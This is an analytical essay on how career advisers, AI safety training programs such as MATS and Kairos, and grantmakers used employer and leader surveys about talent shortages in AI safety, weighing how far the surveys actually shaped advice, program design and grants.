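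80,000 Hours' staff replied that they had stated the difficulty. Where the figures first appear in the survey report, 80,000 Hours wrote that the jobs require a rare combination of skills and that people should not necessarily aim for them. Further down, it explained the difference between keeping a past hire and looking for the next one, and recommended that readers not change their views much because of the numbers. It also wrote that the positions were not for most people.

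The reply is only partly convincing. 80,000 Hours edited the report on October 12 to make its conclusions clearer, so early readers may have seen weaker warnings. The passage that says the jobs are not for most people also tells anyone unsure of their fit that there is "huge value in finding out", and an ambitious graduate could easily remember only the encouragement. 80,000 Hours' staff conceded that they had probably chosen the wrong question, and that their articles had not given enough prominence to the difference between valuing a hire and wanting to make another.

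They also had a reason not to warn too strongly about competition. Several people who went on to do well had almost not applied because they assumed the jobs were too competitive. Stronger warnings would have saved some applicants months of wasted effort but put off others who should have applied. One critic proposed that employers publish a precise description of the person they wanted and the usual number of applicants per place, which would have helped both groups.

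Todd took up a version of that proposal in November 2018, when 80,000 Hours published his list of nine misconceptions about talent gaps. He accepted that 80,000 Hours was partly to blame for them. His corrections were:

1. Problems lack specific skills, not talent in general.
2. A shortage of skills is a matter of degree, and donations usually still help.
3. An organization can be short of both money and skilled people, or of neither.
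4. Different problems have different shortages.
5. Useful jobs also exist in universities, government and companies, which could take on far more people than effective altruism's own organizations.
6. An organization can value its recent hires highly without making more hiring its top priority.
7. A shortage does not make a job easy to get.
8. Raising salaries does not always end a shortage.
9. Shortages can change quickly.

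For AI, Todd replaced the general claim with descriptions of four kinds of people the field lacked. The first was machine-learning researchers who understood safety, especially those able to do field-defining work. The second was operations staff who understood the long-term issues and could run a nonprofit of under 50 people or an academic institute. The third was policy researchers who could do "disentanglement", which means sorting a confused subject into questions that others can work on. The fourth was dedicated people with the expertise and standing to hold influential government posts. These descriptions are much narrower than the survey's checklist items, such as "operations" or "machine learning / AI technical expertise", and few new graduates would fit any of them.

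Todd illustrated the limits of higher pay with the example of an organization of ten equally paid staff, where a 10 percent raise for everyone costs as much as an eleventh salary. As evidence that shortages change quickly, he noted that some positions that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier had recently drawn so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart. He took this as a sign that the movement was finding the right people, but it also meant that applicants could find a worthwhile job almost impossible to get.

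80,000 Hours softened its wording more than its recommendations. Todd still advised people whose skills fitted the shortages to make those jobs their first priority, and he called the more precise notion of skill shortages a big part of the reasoning behind the core advice. He added that readers should start with small tests, such as talking to a few people or making one application, keep a good backup plan and probably not quit their jobs. Those whose skills did not match could build up widely useful experience or earn to give.

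The revision was a response to how readers had understood the leaders' answers, which had not changed between the June survey and November. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours put notices at the top of both the 2015 article and the 2018 report, warning that each could mislead anyone who did not also read the clarifications.

By late 2020 Todd was ready to drop the phrase "talent constraints". Wiblin introduced the podcast with Koehler and colleagues as a chat, not a statement of official positions. In it, Todd suggested that a new graduate with no particular skills might find it a little harder to get a job in these fields than in 2016. He was more optimistic about technical AI safety. DeepMind, OpenAI, nonprofits and universities all had money, he said, so anyone above a certain threshold of skill could usually get a job. That claim is hard to test from outside, because any rejection can be explained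 by saying the applicant fell below the threshold.

### What 80,000 Hours advises now

80,000 Hours now uses its own forecasts about AI to decide which problem most readers should work on. It relies more on surveys and interviews with employers when it recommends jobs within AI safety and advises people on how to prepare for them.

The forecasts led 80,000 Hours to change its focus in 2025. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons: companies might plausibly develop artificial general intelligence within the next decade, the risks are significant, and little work has gone into reducing them. None of these reasons concerns what employers lack. The version 80,000 Hours posted on the forum gave the date as 2030.

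Leaders had favored similar priorities for years, so their answers could have influenced the advice gradually. In the 2018 survey by 80,000 Hours, respondents compared donations to four funds, with the fund for building the movement set at 100. The median rating was 167 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 5 for the global development fund. In a 2017 survey of 1,450 people in the wider movement, 41 percent put reducing poverty first. 80,000 Hours considered several explanations for the difference, including that leaders might have heard better arguments or that organizations might prefer to hire people who agree with them. If the second explanation is right, another survey of leaders would mostly show whom those organizations had hired.

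Forecasts also influence which jobs 80,000 Hours advertises. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026), the job board's manager announced that it would stop listing mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The manager cited the speed of AI progress that year and the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world dramatically, within five years. The board would keep junior posts in those areas, mainly because they teach skills that people could later bring to AI. The manager acknowledged that the employers advertising these junior posts see their value differently.

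According to the announcement, about 88 percent of users since the 2025 change had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, and 8 percent only or mostly on others. The manager cited these figures as reassurance that the board would not lose much of its audience, and added that even a large loss would not have changed the decision. The figures are weak evidence of which staff employers need, because people who want other kinds of work have less reason to visit a board that concentrates on AI. In a forum reply, Barnes said that the board selects jobs for people who expect transformative AI in the coming years.

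Postings on the job board could in principle correct the surveys, since a vacancy shows that an employer is hiring. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyzes the AI safety and security posts that appeared on the board between March 2023 and March 2026. Its author turned to the board after finding that most knowledge of the field's needs was either unwritten or in unpublished documents. But 80,000 Hours lists only jobs that it judges impactful enough, so a kind of job can become more common on the board either because employers want more of those people or because 80,000 Hours has come to value the work more.

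80,000 Hours' current career reviews, which cover governance, technical research, security, hardware and other AI work, use surveys more. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, an undated review for people who could help organizations grow, cites two surveys of AI safety employers, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker. In both, employers had most trouble filling senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and senior program manager. Experts whom 80,000 Hours interviewed agreed, and one found good program managers much harder to hire than researchers.

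That review meets the tests of citation and timing better than anything 80,000 Hours published in 2018. The advice changed less, though, because 80,000 Hours already recommended operations work then. It now wants experienced people, ideally those who have helped an organization grow from a handful of staff to 30 or more, or from 30 to 100. 80,000 Hours itself gives a strong alternative explanation for the change, which is that philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the coming years and organizations need managers to use the money. One nonprofit planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. An adviser who knew of those plans could have predicted the shortage without a survey.

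80,000 Hours also seems to have learned from 2018. This review mentions the difficulty of getting hired in its opening summary and again when it explains why employers turn down experienced managers. Candidates often fail early because they know too little about AI safety to make decisions on an organization's behalf, and busy staff hesitate to spend time teaching them. The review advises candidates to read, write publicly, take on part-time contracts and meet people in the field while applying for jobs.

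The 2025 survey by Barnes and Todd led to advice most directly. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Barnes listed the training that employers had mentioned more than once, with BlueDot's courses first, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. Several employers said a course or fellowship could give a talented person enough background for jobs outside technical research. They also advised applicants to publish their work and recommended startups as a place to learn operations and engineering. The people they found hardest to hire included chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI.

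It is less clear that these answers changed the advice, because 80,000 Hours already recommended conferences and networking, and Barnes linked to its existing guidance on both. In the ranking of training programs, a large, well-known course may come first only because employers can't recommend programs they haven't heard of.

Barnes found the answers encouraging and told readers that they often did not need ten years' experience or niche skills. The review of management careers cites survey evidence that employers most lack senior people. Both can be true, because an organization may find its senior posts hardest to fill and still hire juniors. Some employers told 80,000 Hours that they promote early-career staff because they can't find suitable outsiders. But someone early in a career could read the newsletter as a sign that jobs were plentiful, much as graduates had read the talk of talent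 gaps. Barnes mentioned more than 300 AI safety posts on the job board but did not say how many people applied for each.

80,000 Hours gives much of its current advice in conversation and does not publish it. According to its *Open position*, an advertisement for an adviser, the job involves 10 to 12 serious conversations a week. Advisers work alongside the job board, a headhunting service and an AI tool called AdvisorBot. Applicants for the job do better if they already have contacts in AI safety or have worked in fields such as grantmaking or operations. An adviser with those contacts may hear that an employer needs a research manager long before any survey records it, and published sources would not show whether the resulting advice came from a survey or a contact.

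## How training programs used the answers

A training program can act on employers' answers more directly than a career adviser can, because it chooses its participants and what they spend their time on. MATS is the best case to examine because it publishes detailed accounts of how it selects and supports its fellows. It made several changes that its interviewees would have wanted, but some came before the interviews and others about two years after.

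### What MATS changed after its 2024 interviews

Besides favoring Iterators, yams and colleagues recommended that MATS avoid decisions that would select strongly against Amplifiers, because too few managers were coming from other fields or rising from technical posts. They also thought MATS should be more like a residency than a bootcamp for Connectors, with regular contact with experienced researchers and less emphasis on what they produced in the short term.

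One way to find Iterators is to test programming skill. For the winter 2023–24 program, MATS paid the testing company CodeSignal to test applicants, but could afford tests for only 20 to 32 percent of each mentor's applicants. Of the people it admitted, 40 percent had perfect scores, compared with 15 percent of applicants. For summer 2024, it bought enough tests to screen everyone applying to mentors who required engineering experience. But MATS had wanted a better filter since 2023, and one of its mentors, Ethan Perez, had suggested CodeSignal, so the interviews can at most have confirmed that choice.

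MATS also changed its mix of research topics. Interpretability made up 44 percent of fellows' research that winter, and MATS aimed to reduce it to 35 percent in the summer. It planned to raise the share of oversight and control, which concerns supervising and containing AI systems, from 17 to 27 percent. MATS said it made the change because it thought interpretability took up too large a share, and did not cite employers' requests. The shift is also not evidence of a tilt toward Iterators, since people can run quick experiments in all these areas.

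Supervision changed more. MATS used to offer fellows optional coaching, and fellows with the same mentor might see different staff. In autumn 2023 it tried having a research manager meet each of Perez's fellows every week, ask about the research itself and send Perez a report. MATS then made this its main form of support and planned to hire three or four more research managers for summer 2024. The arrangement probably lets a senior researcher supervise more people, which Teichman's interviewees later said they could not do. However, it came from a trial with one mentor, not from a survey. The mentors also estimated that taking part had improved their mentoring by 18 percent on average, so the program may slightly increase the supply of supervisors.

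The recommendation about Amplifiers had no comparably visible result until autumn 2026, when MATS opened a track for founders, field-builders, generalists and general managers. According to MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, management and the ability to grow increasingly limited the best organizations, and money was arriving faster than they could use it. This goes further than yams and colleagues, who thought that ordinary work experience produced good managers and that special training within AI safety might be unnecessary. The entry requirements partly reflect that view, since one stream asks for experience such as joining a startup early and helping it grow, or five years at a top consultancy, unless the applicant has already run something like a fellowship. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists the track again for winter 2027.

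MATS may offer a residency for Connectors in 2027. It is taking applications until October 31, 2026 for a program that will admit up to 30 residents a year, each with an individual research schedule. One part of the program, called Incubation, is for researchers who want to found a new research agenda or an organization to pursue one, rather than extend an existing agenda. This closely resembles what yams and colleagues had in mind. The resemblance alone doesn't show that their idea influenced MATS, since the program also suits the newer forecast of rising demand for Connectors, and by 2026 MATS had become large enough to run several kinds of program.

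### What employers suggested in late 2025

Teichman's interviewees had little time to supervise, so they needed to avoid hiring the wrong person. Several of their suggestions would let an employer learn more about a candidate before making an offer.

Employers wanted each fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from the mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. MATS reported that ordinary academic references carried little weight because professors call all their students brilliant, whereas employers trusted the judgment of safety researchers they knew. MATS already collected much of this information. In winter 2023–24, mentors rated fellows on technical skill, knowledge of the field, research taste and their reasoning about how their work would reduce risk. By 2026 the four categories were domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission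 alignment, according to the unsigned *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*. These ratings helped MATS judge its own program, but employers wanted an evaluation that candidates could show them.

A question in the unsigned analysis is whether the four scores vary separately or all reflect one overall impression. If they all reflect one impression, an employer would learn little from a longer form beyond how much the mentor liked the fellow's work.

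Kairos, a nonprofit that runs several AI safety talent programs, was also working on this problem. It said it had concluded from its own work that programs had no good way to tell others about promising people. Kairos (2026) described Talent Commons, a database in which programs share information about participants and applicants who consent to it. Candidates can see their profiles, add to them or withdraw. Kairos was testing it with a few organizations in the United States and hoped that employers would eventually search it whenever they were hiring. The database could help people who lack personal contacts, but it could also spread one mentor's lukewarm opinion to every employer in the field.

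Employers asked for longer assessments, because three months was often too short, but also for shorter ones. Programs were already getting longer. In spring 2024, MATS offered a four-month extension, and the number of people taking it rose from 26 to 36. MATS's *Winter 2026* describes an extension of six to 12 months, open to about 80 percent of fellows who apply. Astra, a fellowship run by the Berkeley research center Constellation, started as a three-month project, according to Constellation's *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight*. The *Astra Fellowship* call of September 2025 offered three to six months, and the 2026 *Astra Fellowship* lasts five. Astra lengthened its program before MATS held its late-2025 interviews, so those interviews cannot have prompted the change.

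The shorter format was a four-week work trial meant only to identify good candidates. Employers thought it would let them screen four or five times as many people, though without the research a longer fellowship produces. Cutting three months to four weeks would only about triple the number, so they seem to have assumed larger intakes too. One MATS mentor, Neel Nanda, was already doing something similar in winter 2023–24. He took 30 people into a training phase that ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs, then kept ten, based mainly on the sprint.

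To prepare fellows for technical jobs, employers suggested giving them access to shared computing clusters and large codebases, where they would submit changes for colleagues to review. Frontier AI companies want people who can find their way around a big existing codebase, and fellows don't learn this by building a small project from scratch. MATS gives autumn 2026 fellows $8,000 a month for computing, which pays for larger experiments but doesn't teach them to work in other people's code. The employers' suggestion would help only so much, because companies mostly recruit from their own engineers for jobs building safety measures into products.

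For governance jobs, employers wanted fellows to work inside congressional offices, agencies, think tanks or industry bodies, where they could gain the practical experience that employers found lacking. They valued this far more than a policy project done in isolation. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS sought policy professionals who already knew how government works, particularly from national security, cybersecurity and US–China relations. Admitting these people gives employers experienced candidates sooner than placing novices in government would, but it does not increase the number of people with that experience.

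The last suggestion, a broad grounding in forecasting, the economics of computing and rival theories of how AI could go wrong, conflicts with what MATS had learned from its fellows. yams and colleagues reported that fellows who had to attend seminars rated them lower than later fellows who could choose whether to attend. Attendance at optional sessions fell as each program went on and fellows turned to their research. In winter 2023–24, discussion groups on AI safety strategy got mixed reviews, and MATS decided that future fellows would have to opt in. Employers were thinking about what would make fellows good colleagues after the program, but fellows wanted to protect their time during its ten weeks.

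### The complaint that programs trained the wrong people

In 2025 a former participant in Non-Trivial, a selective pre-university fellowship, argued on the EA Forum that training programs were producing researchers although leaders ranked other skills higher. The critic counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships. Only three were for people who did not want to be researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2 percent of applicants. In Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey, leaders ranked leadership, policy expertise and media skills near the top, and most of the people the critic spoke to agreed that other roles were more urgent than research.

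According to the critic, the imbalance did harm in three ways. Many people running organizations or doing policy work had first been selected as researchers, so they were relying on their second-best ability, while outstanding advocates who fell just short of the research standard never got in. Newcomers learned that research was the only respectable route, so thousands applied to fellowships and few wrote to organizations to offer other kinds of help. Employers looking for a manager might also prefer a MATS graduate who had drifted into management over an experienced manager with a business degree, because MATS looked like proof of commitment. The critic had spent six months after Non-Trivial applying unsuccessfully to fellowships.

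The case was tentative, resting on about 30 hours of research and conversations with people in the field, and the critic noted how little data there was. The survey was also a poor fit because it covered effective altruism as a whole, while most technical AI safety employers interviewed that year had wanted Iterators. So a program that trained researchers was doing what the leaders closest to it had asked for.

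A reader who had done a lot of hiring objected to the critic's summary of the survey, writing that leadership and policy expertise are not forms of management or communication. The reader said plenty of people were already working to train policy experts, but hardly anyone was training leaders because nobody knew how to do it well. Given only the two candidates in the example, the reader would choose the MATS graduate. The reader had trained technical people to be adequate managers on the job, but could not give a business graduate enough technical understanding to decide which projects mattered.

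A former civil servant who researches mathematics agreed. They had once taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organization, and all of the staff had dropped out. The critic told the first reader, "You've changed my mind."

That answer is strongest for research management, which was, or was close to, the critic's example of a management job. It does not show that an events organizer or a recruiter needs to have been a researcher. Even about research managers, people at AI safety organizations disagreed in 2026 interviews. One thought a good project manager without a research background would struggle, and another thought a senior professional could pick up the background in weeks. The hiring reader also conceded part of the complaint, saying that the organization had made four successful hires who had looked less committed to effective altruism than either candidate,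 and might have missed two or three of them if the person reading their applications had not understood what made them stand out. Employers know what MATS is, but a less familiar achievement may mean nothing to them.

Another reply explained why operations might be harder to teach than research. A reader proposed a fellowship that would hire beginners centrally and place them at different organizations for entry-level operations work, but noted that while a weak researcher mostly wastes a mentor's time, bad operations work can seriously damage an organization. A missed payroll, for example, affects everyone. The critic had heard the same concern from organizations reluctant to take inexperienced operations staff. If employers reason this way, a program could agree with leaders about the shortage of operations staff and still be unable to find places where beginners could learn.

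### Mentors, applicants and money

Programs might also have trained researchers simply because researchers were available to mentor, most applicants wanted research careers and funders would pay for them. MATS's records allow a partial check of this explanation.

MATS chooses its mentors first and then lets them choose fellows, because it considers them the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors applied and together asked for about 223 fellows, but MATS had only about 80 places. Twelve advisers from research organizations, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10, and chose among those who scored between 5 and 7 to add variety. It accepted relatively few interpretability researchers and relatively many people who worked on oversight, control or evaluations.

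MATS had much less choice of mentors in governance. In the discussion below its account of winter 2023–24, someone who worked in AI policy argued that MATS was mostly preparing people for the large AI companies and should appoint many more governance mentors. This person wrote that fellows' interests partly resulted from whom MATS selected, and that another fellowship, ERA, was giving two-thirds of its places to governance. Kidd replied that MATS had approached seven governance researchers in summer 2023 and found only one willing to mentor. It had tried again that winter with little success, then had approached 25 and heard from seven who were interested. Kidd wrote that MATS regarded available mentors as "clearly a limiting constraint", partly because other governance programs were already using most of them.

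A lack of mentors therefore explains a good deal about governance in 2023 and 2024, but less about generalists. In 2026, MATS found founders and program directors to mentor its new track. Two years earlier, yams and colleagues noted that Amplifiers ran most field-building organizations, including MATS. Suitable mentors therefore existed then, though they may have been too busy running programs.

Applicants' preferences also explain part of the pattern. Students who run university AI safety groups would make natural generalists, but most of them want to do research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* attributes this to their degrees, often in computer science, and to the better pay in technical jobs. Programs do not always follow applicants' preferences. MATS recommended favoring Iterators in its 2024 report even though many aspiring Connectors were applying. And if the critic's figures are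 right, fellowships outside research were rejecting at least 98 percent of applicants, so a lack of interest seems unlikely, though many applicants may have been unsuitable.

Money affected how many people MATS trained more than what it trained them to do. In winter 2023–24 it could not admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted, and it thought the applicants it narrowly rejected were generally quite talented. After alumni said they would have come for less, it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, and the savings paid for about 18 more fellows. MATS wrote that its funding depended partly on what funders thought of its mentors, so the mentor and money explanations are linked. A program with well-known research mentors could raise money to train researchers, but nobody with a similar reputation was offering to train generalists.

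### Counting the fellows

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation's *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers* reported that 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish research fellowships that year, compared with about 300 in programs for other kinds of work.

The research figure came from a separate analysis of 20 programs, including MATS, Astra, the Anthropic Fellows Program and AI Safety Camp. It combined public and private information with extrapolations from data through late 2024. For the other figure, Kairos and Constellation used mostly public data on seven programs: Tarbell for journalists, Horizon for US policy, Talos for EU policy, two programs for entrepreneurs, one for communicators, and Kairos's own Pathfinder Fellowship for organizers of university groups.

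The research total counts places, and some people take more than one. Kairos and Constellation described the usual path into research as an introductory course, then SPAR, Kairos's large mentoring program, and then MATS. Someone who completed both SPAR and MATS in a year would presumably count twice. An earlier Kairos advertisement listed more than 300 SPAR participants, and later in 2026 Kairos expected to accept well over 500 in a single round. At two rounds a year of 300 to 500 people, SPAR would supply between a quarter and a half of the estimated total. The estimate, extrapolated from 2024, could equally be too low, because the programs have grown quickly since.

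MATS had 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 and planned for 80 the following winter. By 2026 it had about 120 in each cohort, according to the unsigned analysis of its evaluations, and it has moved to three cohorts a year. If cohorts stay that size, it will train about 360 people a year.

The figure of 300 overstates the supply of generalists. Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, so it could account for a large part of the 300, but Kairos and Constellation acknowledged that the vast majority of its fellows still intended to become researchers. The two organizations estimated that Pathfinder and the few field-building places in Astra together led to only five to ten field-building hires a year.

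Programs trained roughly seven or eight researchers for every person in another role. That was something like the existing balance of the workforce, which Kairos and Constellation put at a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. The ratio alone doesn't show that the balance was wrong, because that depends on which posts employers could not fill. Kairos and Constellation relied on their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders, who told them that the hardest posts to fill were for generalists, founders, communicators, chiefs of staff and senior operations people. Kairos and Constellation also had something to gain from describing a gap, because they were announcing a new program for generalists in the same article.

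### Programs for generalists

The new program was the Generator Residency, a three-month stay in Berkeley for 15 to 30 people. Kairos and Constellation argued that the field had more good ideas than people to carry them out, that additional researchers outside the top tenth were adding less, and that AI might automate research sooner than other work. They did not claim that generalists mattered more than researchers. Beginners who wanted to do work other than research had nowhere to prove themselves, because organizations would not trust untested people with critical jobs.

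They distinguished two kinds of operations work. An organization can usually hire an experienced outsider for finance, law or human resources. But program and talent managers need to know the field well enough to notice opportunities an outsider would miss, and the residency was for people in these jobs.

The program's design partly addresses the worry that beginners could do harm. Residents spend the first few weeks proposing projects and meeting people in the field, then run a project of their own with a budget and advice from staff at research organizations such as Redwood and METR. A failed workshop wastes its organizers' time and money but does not disrupt an employer's daily work. The first cohort had 27 residents. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton were running a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering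 a move into AI safety. Others were building a talent directory or supporting university groups, and some worked as chiefs of staff at new and growing organizations, where mistakes would matter more.

Kairos and Constellation aimed to place most job-seeking residents within 12 months of the program's end in August 2026, so no one can yet judge whether they succeeded.

The Generator Residency is the program here most likely to have grown out of leaders' answers. Kairos and Constellation spoke with leaders before starting it, cited those conversations, and had not run such a program before. However, Kairos later attributed its change of strategy in February 2026 to greater confidence in its ability to run ambitious projects and the availability of more money, as well as to what it had learned about shortages. It also said its main funder had substantially shaped the plans that followed.

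Kairos wrote that many programs had turned toward generalists since the April article, and gave MATS's founding track as an example. But the article probably didn't prompt MATS to create that track. Applications closed on June 7, less than two months after the article appeared, and MATS had to recruit mentors first. Kidd had also been telling people since at least January that the field lacked founders and managers. Kairos, Constellation and MATS were probably hearing the same things from many of the same employers.

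Kairos was also expanding its programs for people early in their careers, even though technical employers had told MATS that they lacked the staff to supervise juniors. Kairos had once feared that students would take one to three years to become useful, but it now believed that the most promising took five to nine months, mainly because people felt more urgency and were leaving university or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. The most promising group was perhaps the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30 percent of Pathfinder fellows. Applications to SPAR had risen from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, though the number of good ones had grown more slowly. Kairos planned to hire research managers for SPAR, much as MATS had done, to support newer mentors.

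The new programs for generalists have also had trouble serving beginners. Kairos and Constellation wrote that ambitious junior people could learn these jobs but had no good way in. Early-career generalists in London who had run into that gap started Gen Stream, a pilot program. They thought the Generator Residency was excellent but meant for people with experience, and noted that it ran once a year in the United States. Gen Stream warned applicants that its first cohort might not run if too few suitable people applied.

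## How grantmakers used the answers

Most of the programs described so far depend on donors, so funders' opinions of what the field lacks can determine which programs exist. Funders pay for training programs, for individuals who want to study or change careers, and for organizations that hire people. They often explain these grants by saying the field needs more people, but none of the published explanations below cites a survey of leaders.

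### Grants to training programs

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the project that became MATS. Students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran it on the side, because they thought software engineers needed a summer program to prepare them for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell 2026) quotes this account from Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive. Leaders had answered two surveys by 2019, which could have influenced the grant, but Berger credited the students with the idea. He told the story to show how unpromising some of the best grants looked at first.

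A later grant of $316,000 paid for an eight-week MATS program. Oliver Habryka listed it among the grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor to AI safety, that he thought were particularly good examples for applicants to follow.

Open Philanthropy also gave the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which teaches machine-learning engineering, about $318,000 in July 2024 and about $1.04 million in January 2025. According to the grant descriptions in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, both grants were made because ARENA provides talented people with the skills, tools and environment to improve their engineering and contribute to AI alignment in technical roles. This reason assumes that employers want more such engineers, which the demand for Iterators in MATS's 2024 interviews broadly supports. But Open Philanthropy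 first funded ARENA in November 2023, before MATS began those interviews, so the interviews can at most have encouraged the later grants.

According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the funder started with talent pipelines and early research centers because the field was so small, which was obvious without a survey.

The grant to Kairos is more closely connected to what leaders said. Kairos reported in 2026 that Coefficient Giving would give it $50 million over two years for field-building. That April, Kairos and Constellation had called generalists the field's biggest gap, drawing on talks with leaders. Kairos later added that this gap limited how much new money the field could use well, an argument likely to interest a funder with a growing budget. The argument may have persuaded Coefficient Giving, or the funder may already have agreed. Coefficient Giving's influence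 on Kairos's plans suggests that the two had worked out the priorities together.

### Grants to individuals

In its June 2019 call for applications, the Long-Term Future Fund offered $10,000 to about $100,000 to individuals and small teams. An applicant might spend a few months learning a subject such as microeconomics or functional programming, or a year testing an idea that could grow into an organization. The fund could pay for self-study only if the public would benefit more than the student. It was filling a gap in funding by seeking applicants who needed less money than existing funders were likely to give, and it did not say which staff employers lacked.

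As one example in its call, the fund suggested building a web app that might solve "an operations bottleneck" at organizations working on existential risk. Leaders had ranked operations first in a survey a year earlier, so the phrase may have come indirectly from them.

A reader on the forum LessWrong asked for a list of the operations problems such an app could solve. Oliver Habryka, who had posted the call, answered that he was "not a huge fan" of the phrase (habryka, 2019, *Long Term Future Fund applications open until June 28th*). LessWrong lists the poster as habryka, and the EA Forum version of the call gives Oliver Habryka's name with the contact address that the LessWrong poster calls his own.

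Habryka had never seen anyone use the term "operations" consistently. In his experience, it covered very different tasks, many of them highly skilled, and organizations hoped to find someone who would do them with little autonomy and for comparatively low pay. He agreed that many organizations needed people with specific skills but doubted that they all lacked the same general skill. Without a shared need, he thought, it was much harder to build anything that would help all of them.

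If Habryka was right, a grant to train people in operations would produce candidates whom only some of these employers could use. His remark about pay and autonomy also suggests a cause that training cannot fix. Todd had already replaced the general term with a narrower description in late 2018, but a later call for applications still used the general term, even though the person who posted the call distrusted it.

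By 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund was making about 250 grants a year, worth about $10 million in total, according to its 2023 appeal for donations. Coefficient Giving also funds individuals, and in a newsletter it advertised scholarships, fellowships, support for group organizers and money for career development and transition. In a call for field-building projects, reproduced in Grantable's *Building Capacity to Address Risks from Transformative AI Grant*, it asked for ways to bring in new people, including some from outside computer science and machine learning. That fits leaders' repeated requests for policy staff and managers, but also a general wish for a broader field.

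### Turning an answer into a budget

Funders could use the surveys more directly. In 2018 the organizers asked leaders how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add certain people to the community. Rethink Priorities' 2024 report used leaders' answers to estimate what budget a project could justify. Leaders had said that someone like their typical junior hire was worth, on average, just over $2 million to the community over a lifetime. A project that brought in one such person a year who would not otherwise have joined would therefore seem to justify an annual budget of $2 million, and one with a 10 percent chance of doing so, a budget of $200,000.

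The same reasoning works for a career grant. The smallest increase in the chance of gaining a recruit that makes a grant worthwhile is

cost of the grant ÷ value of the recruit.

The average Long-Term Future Fund grant in 2022 was about $40,000. If a recruit is worth $2 million, a grant of that size would break even by raising the chance of gaining one by 2 percentage points, and almost any plausible applicant would meet that bar. But the median leader valued a second-choice junior candidate at $95,000 to the organization. At that value, the same grant would need to raise the chance by 42 points, and few applicants would qualify.

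The $2 million figure is an average that covers a whole career and can be raised by a few high answers, while the $95,000 figure is a median that covers one employer's benefit from one post. A funder deciding whether to pay for six months of study would need to know which figure is closer to the truth for that applicant, and this can't be determined from the survey.

The EA Infrastructure Fund, which recommended a grant for the survey, warned in advance that readers might defer too much to the results without considering whether those applied to their own situation.

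### Grants that create jobs

Grants to employers are now far larger than those to most training programs. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals include training, but individual employers have received large sums. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, lists more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $160 million for the organization Resolution.

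In September 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended one such grant, $28.7 million over three years to expand the technical research team at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, according to Longterm Wiki. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as another of FAR.AI's main supporters that year.

Coefficient Giving justified the increase on the grounds that AI may soon transform the world and the world is not ready. Its staff also choose grants according to which research they think matters. In a public question-and-answer session (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues 2023, *AMA*), Ajeya Cotra, who then led its technical AI safety work, said she expected well over half the value of that year's projects to come from evidence about dangerous abilities in AI models and from demonstrations that ordinary training can produce misaligned ones. She also said that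 the field was shorter of people who could mentor junior researchers than of junior researchers themselves. MATS's interviewees reported the same shortage two years later, so she did not need their answers to learn of it.

Cotra also described a kind of grant that pays for training and jobs at once. Universities usually cover professors' salaries, but professors must find money for each new student. A grant to a professor therefore creates a research position that comes with supervision, which fellowship programs have to arrange separately.

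Other funders give on a smaller scale. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million. No document cited here links either sum to a survey.

Large grants to employers make it harder to tell how much the surveys influenced grantmakers, because the grants change the next set of answers. An organization that receives money to double its team will soon report that it lacks managers, senior researchers and operations staff. A grantmaker who treats those answers as independent evidence of need and funds more training is partly responding to their own earlier grants.

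### The circle of funders, surveyors and employers

Open Philanthropy staff answered the 2018 questionnaire, and MATS interviewed funders in 2024 and 2025. In its latest report, MATS thanked Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview, and wrote that without their donations it could not run its upcoming programs or keep staff who were essential to the report. These funders also fund many of the employers who answer the surveys.

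People also move between these roles. Asya Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund while working at Open Philanthropy. Jake Mendel worked at Apollo Research, which grew out of MATS, before he became a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. He now helps train future grantmakers as a mentor at MATS, which Coefficient Giving funds. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, his fellows assess proposals, draft parts of future calls for proposals and pitch neglected projects to possible grantees.

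A survey may add little to what funders know because they are already close to the field. Hazell, who worked at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, wrote that grantmakers form their views by reading papers, memos, blog posts and Slack messages, and by talking to researchers, founders, policy experts and other grantmakers. Some of those posts were presumably survey reports, but he did not mention surveys. In the 2023 session, a colleague said that one Open Philanthropy team might periodically survey senior leaders because the organization had no agreed view on questions such as how soon powerful AI would arrive. The colleague did not mention staffing.

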